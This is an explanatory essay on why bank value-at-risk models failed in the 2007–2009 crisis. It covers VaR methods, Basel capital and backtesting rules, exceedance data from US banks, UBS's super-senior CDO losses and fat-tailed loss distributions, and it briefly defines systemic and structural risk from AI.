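# Why value-at-risk models failed in 2008, and what that means for measuring AI risk

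## How value-at-risk works and why banks relied on it

Value-at-risk (VaR) is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio has only a small, stated probability of exceeding over a given period. A bank that reports a one-day 99% VaR of $50 million expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. By the mid-2000s VaR was the standard measure of trading risk at large banks, and supervisors used it to set how much capital banks had to hold against trading losses. The estimates failed in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, called the models "very precise and very wrong" in a 2009 speech, *Why banks failed the stress test*. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied five large US banks and found that losses exceeded VaR too often once the crisis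 began, and that these losses came in clusters.

These banks had years of daily market prices and large staffs to analyse them. Supervisors approved their VaR models in advance and later counted how often losses exceeded the models' estimates. Nobody has a comparable record of serious harm from AI systems. VaR failed even with these advantages, and what we should expect of a number for AI risk depends on why it failed. Some of the reasons are already visible in how banks defined, computed and tested VaR.

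### What the number means

A quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes falls. If 99% of daily losses are smaller than $50 million, $50 million is the 99% quantile. The standard deviation measures how widely outcomes scatter around their average. Correlation, a number between −1 and 1, measures how closely two quantities move together. At 1, they always rise and fall together.

VaR is a quantile of the distribution of losses. For a loss L over the holding period and a confidence level of 99%, it is the smallest amount v that satisfies

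P(L > v) ≤ 1%

Firms choose both the probability and the period, so two firms with identical holdings will report different figures if they choose differently. *Risk Measurement* (Linsmeier and Pearson, 1996), an early introduction to the method, says that theory offers little guidance on the probability. JP Morgan's system used 5% at the time, and Mobil Oil's annual report for 1994 used 0.3%.

VaR is not the most that a bank can lose. The only honest answer to that question, Linsmeier and Pearson observe, is "everything". Nor does the definition put any limit on the losses in the remaining 1%. Two banks can both report a VaR of $50 million when one of them would lose $55 million on a really bad day and the other $5 billion. Expected shortfall fills part of this gap. It is the average loss on those occasions when the loss exceeds the chosen quantile, and it would separate the two banks at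 once. (Regulators have since moved to it, as the BIS's *Internal models approach* sets out.)

### One portfolio, two methods

Suppose a bank holds $6 million of shares and $8 million of bonds. The figures are invented, but the steps are real. Over the past 500 trading days, daily returns had a standard deviation of 1% for the shares and 0.5% for the bonds, and the correlation between the two returns was 0.25.

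The quickest method assumes that returns follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In money, one standard deviation is $60,000 a day for the shares and $40,000 for the bonds. The two do not simply add up, because shares and bonds do not always fall on the same day. For the whole portfolio the standard deviation is

√(60,000² + 40,000² + 2 × 0.25 × 60,000 × 40,000) = $80,000

A normal variable lands more than 2.326 standard deviations on the bad side of its average 1% of the time. If the average daily return is close enough to zero to ignore, then

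99% one-day VaR = 2.326 × $80,000 ≈ $186,000

With a correlation of 1, the same holdings would have a VaR of about $233,000. The $47,000 difference is the reduction the bank claims for diversification, and it depends entirely on the estimated correlation.

Historical simulation does without the bell curve. The bank takes the moves in shares and bonds on each of the past 500 trading days and applies each day's pair of moves to what it holds today. That produces 500 hypothetical profits and losses, which the bank sorts. Suppose that these are the six worst:

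| Rank | Shares | Bonds | Loss on today's portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.6% | −0.6% | $324,000 |
| 2 | −4.1% | −0.4% | $278,000 |
| 3 | −3.2% | −0.9% | $264,000 |
| 4 | −4.2% | +0.1% | $244,000 |
| 5 | −3.0% | −0.6% | $228,000 |
| 6 | −3.0% | −0.3% | $204,000 |

Five of the 500 outcomes, or 1%, are worse than the sixth-worst, a loss of $204,000, so the 99% VaR is $204,000. Expected shortfall is the average of those five losses, about $268,000. Assuming a normal distribution would have given an expected shortfall of $213,000. Historical simulation gives higher figures here because the record contains more very bad days than a normal distribution allows for, and the method includes them without needing a theory of why they occur. But the result depends entirely on a handful of days, and no hypothetical loss can be larger than the one that the worst day in the record would produce.

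Of the five banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's sample, three used standard historical simulation, a fourth used a version that responded more to recent volatility, and the fifth drew random outcomes from a distribution fitted to its data. Historical simulation was popular largely because it was practical. A large bank's portfolio can depend on several thousand prices and rates, and historical simulation doesn't require a table of how each one varies with every other. For 3,000 prices and rates, that table would have about 4.5 million distinct entries. The banks' records went back between one and five years, about three on average.

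### From the 4:15 report to RiskMetrics

Haldane traces the rise of VaR to the stock market crash of October 1987. By 1989 Dennis Weatherstone, JP Morgan's chairman, wanted a single daily report, the "4:15 report", that combined all of the firm's market risks and estimated how much it could lose if the next day was relatively bad. In October 1994 the bank published its method under the name RiskMetrics. According to MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics*, the release consisted of a fifty-page technical document and free data on volatilities and correlations for roughly twenty markets. MSCI sells products descended from RiskMetrics and has a reason to play up its importance, but Linsmeier and Pearson, writing less than two years after the release, also say it gave the use of VaR a tremendous push. They cite a 1994 survey in which 43% of derivatives dealers already used some form of VaR and another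 37% planned to by the end of 1995.

VaR appealed to banks because it combines risks measured in different units into one sum of money that a board can read and the bank can recompute every evening. A trading firm measures interest-rate risk per basis point and some option risk per change in volatility, so it cannot simply add the two. A manager who has sold Deutsche marks and bought Dutch guilders knows that the two positions nearly cancel, but a list of positions does not show how closely. Linsmeier and Pearson expected traders to treat VaR as one tool among many, and thought only senior managers would ever rely on it alone. Even for senior managers, they expected stress tests, which estimate the loss in a specified bad scenario, to accompany it.

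### The capital rule

Regulation gave banks another reason to build these models. In 1993 the Basle (now Basel) Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of supervisors and central bankers from twelve industrial countries, proposed a standard formula for the capital that banks should hold against market losses. Many banks replied that their own models were far more accurate, according to an account that the BIS published (the Bank for International Settlements, where the Committee meets). The Committee examined those models in 1994, found the results reassuring, and in January 1996 agreed to let banks use them. The terms appear in the Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996). A bank had to hold the larger of two amounts:

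- the previous day's VaR;
- the average VaR of the past sixty business days, times a multiplier of at least 3.

Under this rule, VaR meant the 99% figure over ten trading days, calculated from at least one year of data. Banks could choose the type of model, according to the amendment's text on the BIS site, and could multiply a one-day figure by the square root of ten to get a ten-day figure. This shortcut is exact only if daily results are independent and equally volatile. For the portfolio above, it turns the normal-formula VaR of $186,000 into about $588,000. If the ten-day VaR stayed at that level for sixty days, the bank would need three times that amount in capital, about $1.77 million, or just under 13% of the portfolio's value.

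Banks complained that a multiplier of 3 was too high, and some argued that their models were so precise that they needed no multiplier at all. The Committee replied that market prices have fat tails, meaning that extreme moves are much more common than under a normal distribution. It added that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and that models cannot adequately capture exceptional events. Regulators had therefore identified most of the models' weaknesses more than ten years before the crisis exposed them, and they used a round number that they judged reasonable to allow for them. They did not mention that banks acting on similar models might move the market themselves.

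The final rule was looser than the April 1995 draft in one respect. The draft let banks reduce their VaR to reflect diversification within a category, such as equities or interest rates, but made them add up the VaR figures across categories. The final rule also let them use correlations across categories if the supervisor found the bank's method sound. For the shares and bonds above, this lowers the VaR from $233,000 to $186,000. The Committee wanted to reward banks for spreading their risks, which is sensible as long as the correlations hold.

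### The backtest

Supervisors checked the models by counting exceedances, the days on which a bank's actual loss was larger than its VaR forecast. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate 99% model should produce two or three. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorted banks into zones by their number of exceedances and raised the capital multiplier for those with too many.

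| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | Added to the multiplier | Chance for an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 0 | 89.2% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 0.40 to 0.85 | 10.8% |
| Red | 10 or more | 1.00 | about 0.03% |

A bank in the yellow zone could avoid the increase by showing that its model was sound, but in the red zone the increase was meant to be automatic.

The test rarely rejects a good model, but it also passes many poor ones. By the Committee's figures, a model that covers 98% of days instead of the intended 99%, and so produces twice as many exceedances as it should, still lands in the green zone 44% of the time. A model that covers 97% does so 13% of the time, and if results were normally distributed, its VaR would be about a fifth too small. The Committee acknowledged the problem and preferred a weak test to none, which seems right. But a year of data is barely enough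 to check a forecast of the worst day in a hundred, and it is nearly useless for rarer losses. A correct forecast of the worst day in a thousand would have no exceedances in 78% of years. If such losses were twice as frequent as forecast, there would still be none in 61% of years.

The backtest had other gaps. The probabilities in the table assume that one day's result is independent of the next. The Committee knew that a major shift in markets could cause many exceedances in quick succession, and it allowed supervisors to be lenient in extraordinary cases of that kind. The count also ignores the size of losses. A loss one dollar over VaR and a loss of ten times VaR each count as one exceedance, although supervisors could consider the difference when deciding how to respond. Finally, the backtest used one-day figures, because the Committee doubted that a ten-day comparison would be meaningful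 when portfolios change so much in that time. It therefore did not directly test the ten-day figure used to set capital.

### Securitised loans

The largest losses of the crisis came from securitised loans. Securitisation turns loans into tradable bonds. A lender sells thousands of mortgages to a company that exists only to hold them. The company raises the money by issuing bonds, which it repays from the borrowers' instalments. The bonds are divided into slices, or tranches, that bear losses in a fixed order. For example, if the pool contains $100 million of loans, the bottom tranche of $5 million might take the first losses and the next $15 million those that follow, so the top $80 million would lose nothing until the pool had lost more than $20 million. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) repeats the process with a pool of bonds or other debts. Before 2007, many CDOs held middle tranches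 from a large number of mortgage deals. A CDO's super-senior tranche bears losses last, and before the crisis it generally had the top credit rating, AAA.

A super-senior tranche is safe as long as defaults do not arrive together. If borrowers default independently, a large pool of loans will almost never lose a fifth of its value. A nationwide fall in house prices may well cause a loss that large, and it can wipe out the middle tranches of many mortgage deals at once. VaR was poorly suited to super-senior tranches because it is computed from past price moves, so an asset whose price had hardly moved added little to it, however much that asset might later lose. The Basle Committee had also noted in 1996 that banks' models generally did not capture default risk, and it kept a minimum capital charge for that reason.

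### Systemic and structural risk from AI

Systemic AI risk, in the sense closest to finance, is harm that spreads across many systems or institutions or strikes them together, as when thousands of firms rely on one model and its flaw affects them all on the same day. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. Its definition mentions harm that propagates at scale, but ties the risk to a model's capabilities, whereas in finance the risk lies in the links and shared exposures between institutions. Structural AI risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, without one accident or misuse as its cause. For example, developers might each cut their safety testing short because their rivals do. The idea comes from Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From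 AI* (2019), which argues that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves such harm out. Structural risk is harder than systemic risk to express in a form like VaR, since it may produce no separate events to count.

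## What the models reported and what the banks lost

For each trading day, large US banks gave the Federal Reserve their VaR forecast and the amount their trading businesses then made or lost. O'Brien and Szerszen, who worked at the Fed, used these figures to check five banks' forecasts. Four of the records start between 1999 and 2001 and the fifth in 2005, and all run through the main events of the crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen date the crisis from June 2007, about when the market for mortgage securities first broke down. They replaced the banks' names with numbers and rescaled the money amounts to keep the banks anonymous. This doesn't affect rates or ratios, but it means the results don't show losses in dollars.

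| Bank | Exceedance rate before June 2007 | Exceedance rate from June 2007 | Exceedances in 250 days at the crisis rate | Largest loss beyond VaR, as a multiple of the bank's average crisis VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 4.0% | 10 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.0% | 10.0% | 25 | 38 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 8 or 9 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 13 | 26 |
| 5 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 7 | 2.7 |

An accurate 99% VaR would have produced an exceedance rate close to 1% in both periods. Before June 2007 the rates were far below that, and two banks had no exceedances. Afterward, all five had far too many. At the later rates, three of the banks would have reached the red zone of the Basle backtest and the other two the yellow zone.

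The last column shows how far the worst losses exceeded VaR. On its worst day, bank 2's loss exceeded its VaR by 38 times its average VaR. The number of exceedances, rather than a single loss of this kind, refutes a VaR forecast.

### Too high, then too low

The forecasts before the crisis were also wrong, but they were too high. Average VaR was roughly twice the loss that the banks actually exceeded on 1% of days. Part of the gap arose because VaR covered only changes in the value of a bank's positions, while the daily results also included fees, commissions and interest, which are usually positive. A bank with a VaR of $50 million that takes in $10 million of fees a day has to lose more than $60 million on its positions before the backtest records an exceedance. (Basel rules that took effect in 2013 removed this income from the comparison.) The same income offset some of the banks' trading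 losses during the crisis, so their forecasts of those losses were even worse than they appear in the table.

Over the whole period, though, four of the five banks had exceedance rates that did not differ significantly from 1%, so chance alone could explain the gap. Their low rates in calm years offset their high rates in the crisis. Suppose a bank has 2 exceedances in 1,600 calm days and 16 in 400 crisis days. Its total is 18 in 2,000 days, or 0.9%, while an accurate model would average 20. A test that compares only the totals would pass this bank, although its rate is about 0.1% in the calm period and 4% in the crisis. The one bank that failed was presumably bank 2, whose crisis rate was too high for the quiet years to offset.

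This is why O'Brien and Szerszen also tested whether exceedances were independent. One test is for whether an exceedance is more likely on the day after another exceedance than on other days. A second examines the gaps between exceedances, which should show no pattern if the model is right. Over the full period, O'Brien and Szerszen decisively reject independence at every bank, since almost all the exceedances came after June 2007.

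The evidence that exceedances clustered during the crisis is more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. The tests reject independence at the 5% level for banks 1, 4 and 5, but not for banks 2 and 3. Bank 2 had an exceedance every two weeks on average, which was frequent enough to leave little clustering to detect, so its result doesn't show that its model performed well.

Clustering matters because a bank sets aside capital for losses that it expects to be spread out. One loss beyond VaR every five months is a nuisance, but ten in five months threaten the bank's survival when other banks are also losing money and nobody wants to lend. The average rate over ten years can be the same in both cases.

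Banks' VaR models had shown a similar pattern before 2007. In a 2002 study of six large US banks, O'Brien and Jeremy Berkowitz found that VaR was generally too high, but that losses exceeded it in a cluster after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (2017), the journal version of O'Brien and Szerszeń's later study, added the years after the crisis and found that VaR was once again too high. The models overstated risk in calm markets and understated it in turbulent ones, which made them poor warning systems.

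The immediate problem was that the banks' VaR responded too slowly. During the crisis, the size of their daily gains and losses varied mostly within quarters, while their VaR varied mostly over periods longer than a quarter. Average VaR across the five banks rose slowly until late 2008. At banks 2 and 4, VaR barely moved and did not significantly predict the size of the next day's gain or loss. At the other three, it still had some predictive power. The choice of method does not explain this difference, because two of those three banks used standard historical simulation, and so did one of the other two. However, models that updated their volatility estimates every day did perform better than the banks' own.

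### How UBS lost sight of $50 billion

Exceedance rates reveal little about why a particular bank lost a particular sum. The best-documented case is UBS, the Swiss bank, which wrote down its assets (reduced their value in its accounts) by about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, far more than most of its competitors. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, which supervised the bank, investigated and published a summary as *Subprime Crisis* (2008). About $21.7 billion of the write-downs came from super-senior tranches of CDOs. Nearly all the rest came from the desk that invested the bank's spare cash, which had bought AAA-rated securities backed by loans, and from Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house investment fund.

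UBS's CDO desk put together CDOs and sold most of the tranches to investors. The super-senior tranches were hard to sell because they paid so little interest, so the desk kept them. Holding them was profitable because UBS's AA+ rating let it borrow cheaply, and it passed this funding on to all its trading desks on the same terms. But the margin on each dollar was thin, so the desk needed a very large position to make a significant profit. By the time the crisis began, it held about $50 billion of these tranches, having added to them in the first half of 2007. UBS eventually wrote down more than 40% of that amount.

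The position hardly appeared in the bank's risk reports, though it was large enough that it should have dominated them. Because super-senior tranches were rated AAA, UBS's risk systems treated them as carrying about the same risk as AAA corporate or government bonds. The desk also hedged the small risk it thought remained, partly with protection from bond insurers, whose own solvency depended on the same mortgages, and partly with trades that covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. UBS then reported its positions net of hedges and left those it considered fully hedged, which it called "VaR neutral", out of the totals that went to senior management.

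Suppose a bank holds $10 billion of tranches, with protection against the first 3% of losses, or $300 million. If the tranches lose 2% of their value, the protection covers the whole loss. If they lose 43%, roughly the proportion that UBS wrote off, the bank bears $4 billion of the $4.3 billion loss. Whether the holding counts as hedged therefore depends on how large a loss the bank thinks possible. Anyone judging by the past prices of AAA bonds would have thought 3% was ample. Because the estimated risk was low, a thin hedge looked complete, and the position was then left out of the estimate because it was hedged.

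Other controls might have caught the problem, but capital rules required little capital against these holdings because their rating was so high, and most of UBS's business lines had no limit on the face value of what they could hold. Senior management never received a concise overview of the bank's subprime positions, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission concluded that UBS did not know the extent of its exposure until August 2007. At that point, UBS had 173.8 billion Swiss francs of positions that would lose money if the US mortgage market fell, and 66.1 billion that would gain.

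Stress tests were supposed to cover what VaR left out, and UBS's top executives relied on them more than on any other risk tool. But the bank had built its scenarios from historical statistics too, and had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. The desk that managed the bank's cash also assumed it could sell its AAA securities within a month at an acceptable price. It could not, and UBS lost almost $2 billion on securities it had intended as a cash reserve.

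### A wrong forecast and a missing risk

An exceedance rate of 3% or 4% is what one would expect from a VaR model that covers the right positions but underestimates how far their prices move. A bank can try to repair such a model by using more recent data, assuming fatter tails, or multiplying the result by three, as the Basle Committee did. UBS had some of this problem too, since its data window was only five years. But these repairs would have done little for a position that the bank treated as VaR neutral, because the position added zero to the VaR figure.

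A backtest also fails to reveal a risk missing from the model until the bank has recorded the loss. As long as a bank values its super-senior tranches at close to face value, they produce no daily losses and no exceedances, so the model appears to work perfectly. When the bank then marks the tranches down sharply, a decline that may have taken months enters the accounts all at once. Some of the enormous one-day losses at banks 2 and 4 may have arisen this way, but the anonymised data are not detailed enough to confirm it.

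The two kinds of error are not always easy to separate. Some firms included super-senior tranches in their VaR, but the tranches were too new to have a useful price history, so the firms used the price history of AAA corporate bonds instead. Their VaR nominally covered the tranches but was based on the risk of a different asset. A company with a AAA rating usually gets into difficulty because of its own problems, whereas a pool of mortgage bonds gets into difficulty when the whole housing market falls. As losses use up the tranches below it, a super-senior tranche also becomes more sensitive to each further default, so its price can hold steady for a long time and then drop quickly, a pattern the corporate bond history would not have shown.

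### Did the models fail, or the managers?

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, had attacked VaR since the 1990s. He argued that nobody can estimate the probability of rare, large losses from a short record of prices, and that a precise figure does harm because people trust it and take more risk. On this view, 2008 was the failure he had predicted. Philippe Jorion, a finance professor who wrote the standard textbook on VaR, had defended the method against Taleb in print in 1997. In his view, VaR gives a useful rough idea of the size of ordinary losses and was never meant as a worst case. After the crisis, Jorion acknowledged serious deficiencies in banks' models, but he pointed out that even flawless risk management cannot rule out large losses, since some result from business decisions or bad luck.

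The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's explanation is closer to Jorion's and focuses mainly on organisation. UBS's board had set its investment bank ambitious growth targets while asking it to take little risk. The bank had no firm limits on balance sheet size, and in March 2007 a risk committee rejected a proposal to introduce them. The bank began its approval process for the hedging trades only after the desk had taken on the tranches, which made refusal awkward. Internal auditors warned a risk committee that AAA-rated CDO tranches could deteriorate suddenly. The committee asked for a closer look at the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had started. According to Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, the bank's own inquiry also described the investment bank's dependence on VaR as "inappropriate".

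Yet the Commission found no sign that anyone had knowingly taken ruinous risks for a bonus, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. The people who built up the positions trusted the bank's risk controls. This fits Taleb's argument rather well. If a model assigns a position zero risk, and managers make decisions from reports that omit such positions, it is odd to blame the managers alone for missing the danger.

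It is also easy to say after any loss that management should have known. UBS's own research analysts published plenty of evidence in 2007 that the subprime market was getting worse, and the bank did not act on it. But even the analysts did not expect AAA-rated securities to suffer, and they gave no warning about them. Separating bad management from bad luck requires comparing UBS with firms that faced the same market with similar tools.

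### Eleven firms compared

Supervisors from France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States made such a comparison in late 2007. They sent a questionnaire to eleven of the largest banks and securities firms and met their senior managers in November. They published the results as the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008).

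On VaR forecasts, the comparison favours Taleb. The firms reported between 2 and 16 exceedances in the third quarter of 2007 alone. An accurate 99% model would average fewer than one a quarter, so the best firm had about three times too many, and the worst had a loss beyond VaR on roughly one trading day in four. When firms recalculated VaR with more recent data, most of the figures rose by between 30% and 80%, and some at least tripled. Most firms still told the supervisors that their VaR had performed as expected. They may have meant that a measure built on past prices can't be expected to anticipate a shock larger than those in its data. That is true, but it is a serious limitation in a measure that also determined their capital.

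Losses, by contrast, differed a great deal from one firm to the next, and most of the losses came from super-senior tranches. The Senior Supervisors Group found several practices that separated the firms which did well from those which did badly:

- Firms that did well distrusted credit ratings on complex securities and worked out for themselves what the underlying loans were worth. The few that had their own valuation models for super-senior tranches before the third quarter of 2007 could sell or hedge in time.
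- They looked at several measures of risk, including the plain face value of their positions, which depends on no assumption about correlations or hedges.
- Some used what their consumer lending businesses knew about rising defaults to decide how much mortgage risk to hold elsewhere in the firm.
- When they were unsure of a price, some sold a small part of the holding to find out.

Firms with heavy losses tended to accept the output of one main risk system. Several said their systems assigned no net risk to a bond combined with insurance on that bond, however large the position. They kept valuing super-senior tranches at or near face value while the underlying mortgages deteriorated.

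Timing mattered too. At some firms managers raised their concerns with senior executives as early as the summer of 2006, which left up to a year to reduce exposure while it was still cheap to do so. Others did not have this discussion until 2007. The Swiss Commission itself noted that some of UBS's competitors began to cut back in the third quarter of 2006. This sits awkwardly with its statement that no one could have foreseen the practical implications of the crisis or how fast it would unfold. Perhaps nobody foresaw the details, but several firms saw enough to sell. (The Commission had a stake in the question, since by its own account supervisors also missed the danger.)

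The comparison has weaknesses as evidence. The supervisors knew which firms had lost money when they judged which had been well run, so they may have mistaken luck for discipline. They didn't name the firms or say how many followed each practice, so outsiders cannot check the pattern. The sample was small, at eleven firms, and the review stopped at the end of 2007, before the worst of the crisis. A firm that looked prudent then might not have looked so a year later. The Senior Supervisors Group's follow-up, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008*, drew on interviews with thirteen firms at the end of 2008. According to Investment Executive, the supervisors concluded that weaknesses in governance, incentives, computer systems and internal controls still required substantial work. They again emphasised organisation, although supervisors who had approved the models might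 be expected to prefer that explanation.

### Ten small losses at Goldman Sachs

Goldman Sachs's experience supports the supervisors' account. Joe Nocera reported in the *New York Times* in January 2009 that the firm's mortgage business had lost small sums on ten trading days in a row in December 2006. David Viniar, the chief financial officer, told Nocera that the firm compared its daily results with its risk models, and that after the tenth day senior people met to discuss the losses. They decided to reduce exposure to mortgages.

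If each of the ten losses was smaller than that day's VaR, the backtest would have recorded no exceedances. But even for a business that loses money on half of all days, the probability of ten losses in a row would be about one in a thousand, if the days were independent. Trading businesses at large banks lost money much less often than that before June 2007, on only 8% to 17% of days at four of the banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's study. Those figures are for whole banks, and a single mortgage desk would be less steady, but people at Goldman still had good reason to think something had changed.

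Goldman told this story itself, after the event, and did not mention any other runs of small losses that led to meetings but turned out to be false alarms. It also needed honest prices to notice the losses. If its traders had valued their mortgage holdings at face value, as some competitors did with super-senior tranches, no losses would have appeared.

Goldman differed in that people there were watching something besides VaR and had the authority to act on it. Its experience doesn't show that its models were better. In August 2007, Viniar described market moves as 25-standard-deviation events, which no firm with an accurate model would expect to see.

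The evidence supports blaming both the models and the managers. Forecasts failed at all five of the Fed's banks and, judging by their exceedances, at all eleven of the supervisors' firms. But firms with bad forecasts had very different losses, so bad forecasts alone cannot explain a loss like UBS's. UBS also held a huge position that it had decided to count as riskless, based at least as much on a credit rating as on VaR. Jorion's side is right that better managers could have avoided much of the damage with the models they had. Taleb was also right to warn about false confidence, because UBS's managers failed to examine the position in large part because of the model's output.

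## Fat tails in a single series of losses

By mid-August 2007, one of Goldman Sachs's hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar told the *Financial Times* that the firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Some commentators took this to mean a once-in-100,000-years event. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculated the real figures for normally distributed losses. A daily loss of 5 standard deviations or more would occur about once in 13,932 years, a loss of 8 less than once in the history of the universe, and a loss of 25 about once in 1.3 × 10^135 years. Haldane reached a similarly absurd number and concluded that the model was wrong.

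A distribution with fatter tails might still have made Viniar's losses believable. With tails as fat as those of ordinary share prices, a 25-standard-deviation day comes about once in 295 years. That result doesn't support Dowd and colleagues, who invited anyone who disagreed with them to do the calculation. They conceded in a footnote that real losses have fat tails, but argued that such a day would remain practically impossible even if it were 10^100 times more likely.

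### Power laws and the tail index

A distribution has a power-law tail if, for large losses x,

P(X > x) ≈ C·x^(−α)

The constant C sets the level of the probabilities, and the tail index α determines how fast they fall as losses grow. A lower α means a fatter tail. If α is 3, doubling the loss divides its probability by 2³ = 8, however large the loss was. Under a normal distribution, going from 5 standard deviations to 10 divides the probability by about 4 × 10^16, and the next doubling divides it by far more.

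The tail index α also determines which moments are finite. The moment of order m is the average of X^m. The mean is the first moment, the variance depends on the second, and kurtosis, a common measure of how heavy the tails are, depends on the fourth. Losses around x contribute to the moment of order m in proportion to x^(m−1)·P(X > x), which for a power law is proportional to x^(m−1−α). The total of these contributions is finite only if m is less than α.

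| Tail index | Mean | Variance | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| α of 1 or less | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| above 1, up to 2 | finite | infinite | infinite |
| above 2, up to 4 | finite | finite | infinite |
| above 4 | finite | finite | finite |

An infinite moment is easy to miss because the moment computed from any record of losses is finite. But if the true variance is infinite, the variance computed from data never converges as more data arrive. It drifts lower through quiet periods and jumps with each new extreme loss. VaR avoids this problem because it is a quantile, which is finite for every tail index α. Expected shortfall, however, is infinite if α is 1 or less.

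Haldane compared UK share returns in the decade before the crisis with a longer record that includes the South Sea bubble of 1720, and found that kurtosis was 16 times higher over the longer record. He attributed the gap to an unusually calm decade, which is probably most of the explanation. But if α is below 4, kurtosis has no finite true value, and sample kurtosis tends to rise as the record gets longer. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if the market had not changed.

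### How fat are the tails of share prices?

Louis Bachelier described price changes with a normal distribution in 1900. In 1963 Benoit Mandelbrot found that large moves in cotton prices were too common to fit one. He proposed using other members of the stable distributions, a family that includes the normal. If daily changes are independent and follow a stable distribution, monthly changes follow one of the same shape. Every stable distribution except the normal has a tail index below 2 and therefore an infinite variance. If Mandelbrot was right, the standard deviations and correlations in a bank's VaR formula were estimates of quantities that don't exist.

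Later studies used far more data and found tails thinner than Mandelbrot had proposed, but still much fatter than those of a normal distribution. *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations* (1998) covers every trade on three major US stock markets in 1994 and 1995. It reports a tail index α of 3.1 for gains and 2.84 for losses, with the power law fitting from 2 to 100 standard deviations. When α is near 3, the variance is finite but the kurtosis is not, so the standard deviation is well defined yet a poor guide to extremes.

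Later studies have also produced estimates close to 3. Pan and Sinha, in *Inverse cubic law of index fluctuation distribution in Indian markets*, found the same value in one-minute and daily data. *Multivariate Distributions in Non-Stationary Complex Systems II* (2024) gives an index slightly above 3 for combined returns on 479 stocks in early 2014. According to *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025), estimates across other markets and sampling frequencies have consistently been around 3.

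The "inverse cubic law" is still only a rule of thumb. *Financial Return Distributions* (2021), a review of this research, rejects the idea that the index is universal and cites values between 2.5 and 4 for different stocks. It adds that exponential and stretched exponential functions can also approximate the tails. These functions eventually fall faster than any power law, so the choice of function greatly affects the estimated probability of losses larger than any on record. *Nonuniversal distributions of stock returns in an emerging market* (2010) notes that studies of different markets, periods and time scales have found shapes ranging from exponential to power-law.

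The tail index is hard to estimate even within one market. In *Why risk is so hard to measure*, Danielsson and Zhou (2017) estimated an average index of 3.31 for US stocks, with values for individual stocks ranging from 1.71 to 5.78. Some of that spread must be estimation error, since each stock has few extreme days. In an earlier version of the paper, they had inferred an index of about 4.0 from the average ratio of expected shortfall to VaR.

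Xavier Gabaix and colleagues have proposed that a tail index near 3 results from the size of trades. In their model, trading volume has a tail index of 1.5, and prices move in proportion to the square root of volume. A price move larger than x then requires a volume larger than some multiple of x², and the probability of that is proportional to (x²)^(−1.5), or x^(−3). Other models produce fat tails from herding, in which investors buy because they see others buying. If either explanation is right, the index depends on who trades and how, so the value for shares may not apply to a mortgage security that hardly trades.

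### The 25-standard-deviation day, recalculated

Student's t distribution looks like the normal distribution in the middle but has power-law tails. Its tail index equals a parameter called the degrees of freedom. With three degrees of freedom, and scaled so that the standard deviation is 1, the probability of a loss greater than k is

P(X > k) = (1/π)·[arctan(1/k) − k/(1 + k²)] ≈ 0.21·k^(−3) for large k

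The table gives the average wait for a daily loss of at least the stated size, in years of 250 trading days. All three distributions have the same variance. The figures for the normal distribution come from Dowd and colleagues.

| Loss in standard deviations | Normal | Student t, α = 4 | Student t, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 days | 42 days | 49 days |
| 3 | 741 days | 151 days | 144 days |
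| 5 | 13,932 years | 3.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 5 × 10^20 years | 55 years | 19 years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10^135 years | 2,100 years | 295 years |

At 2 standard deviations the three distributions hardly differ, so we can learn little from ordinary days about which one is right. If α is 3, the normal distribution is already wrong by a factor of more than 5,000 at 5 standard deviations. Whether α is 3 or 4 makes little practical difference there, but at 25 standard deviations the wait for a loss that large is seven times as long if α is 4.

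The 295-year wait also applies to only one series of prices. A bank that follows 3,000 prices, each with an α of 3, should see a 25-standard-deviation fall in one of them about every 25 trading days on average, so one such fall somewhere in a large bank's books would be unremarkable. If the prices move together, the falls will cluster, but their average frequency will be the same.

Fat tails can plausibly explain one of the losses Viniar described, but not several in a row in the same portfolio. If days are independent and α is 3, two such losses in succession would occur about once in 22 million years, and three about once in 1.6 trillion years, which is more than a hundred times the age of the universe.

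In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) suggest that the losses on successive days were linked. They had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy that buys the previous day's worst-performing US shares and bets against the best-performing ones. It lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on 7, 8 and 9 August. Its daily returns in 2006 had a standard deviation of 0.52%, so the last two losses were about 5.4 and 5.5 standard deviations. Even with an α of 3, two such losses in a row would occur only about once in 2,600 years if the days were independent. On 10 August the strategy gained 5.92%.

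Khandani and Lo suggest that a large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, which moved prices against other funds with similar positions and led some of them to sell too. The rebound supports this, because prices tend to recover when a forced sale ends, whereas bad news about companies would have had a lasting effect. Khandani and Lo call their account tentative and say it rests on indirect evidence. But it explains why the losses came on consecutive days, which a tail index cannot explain.

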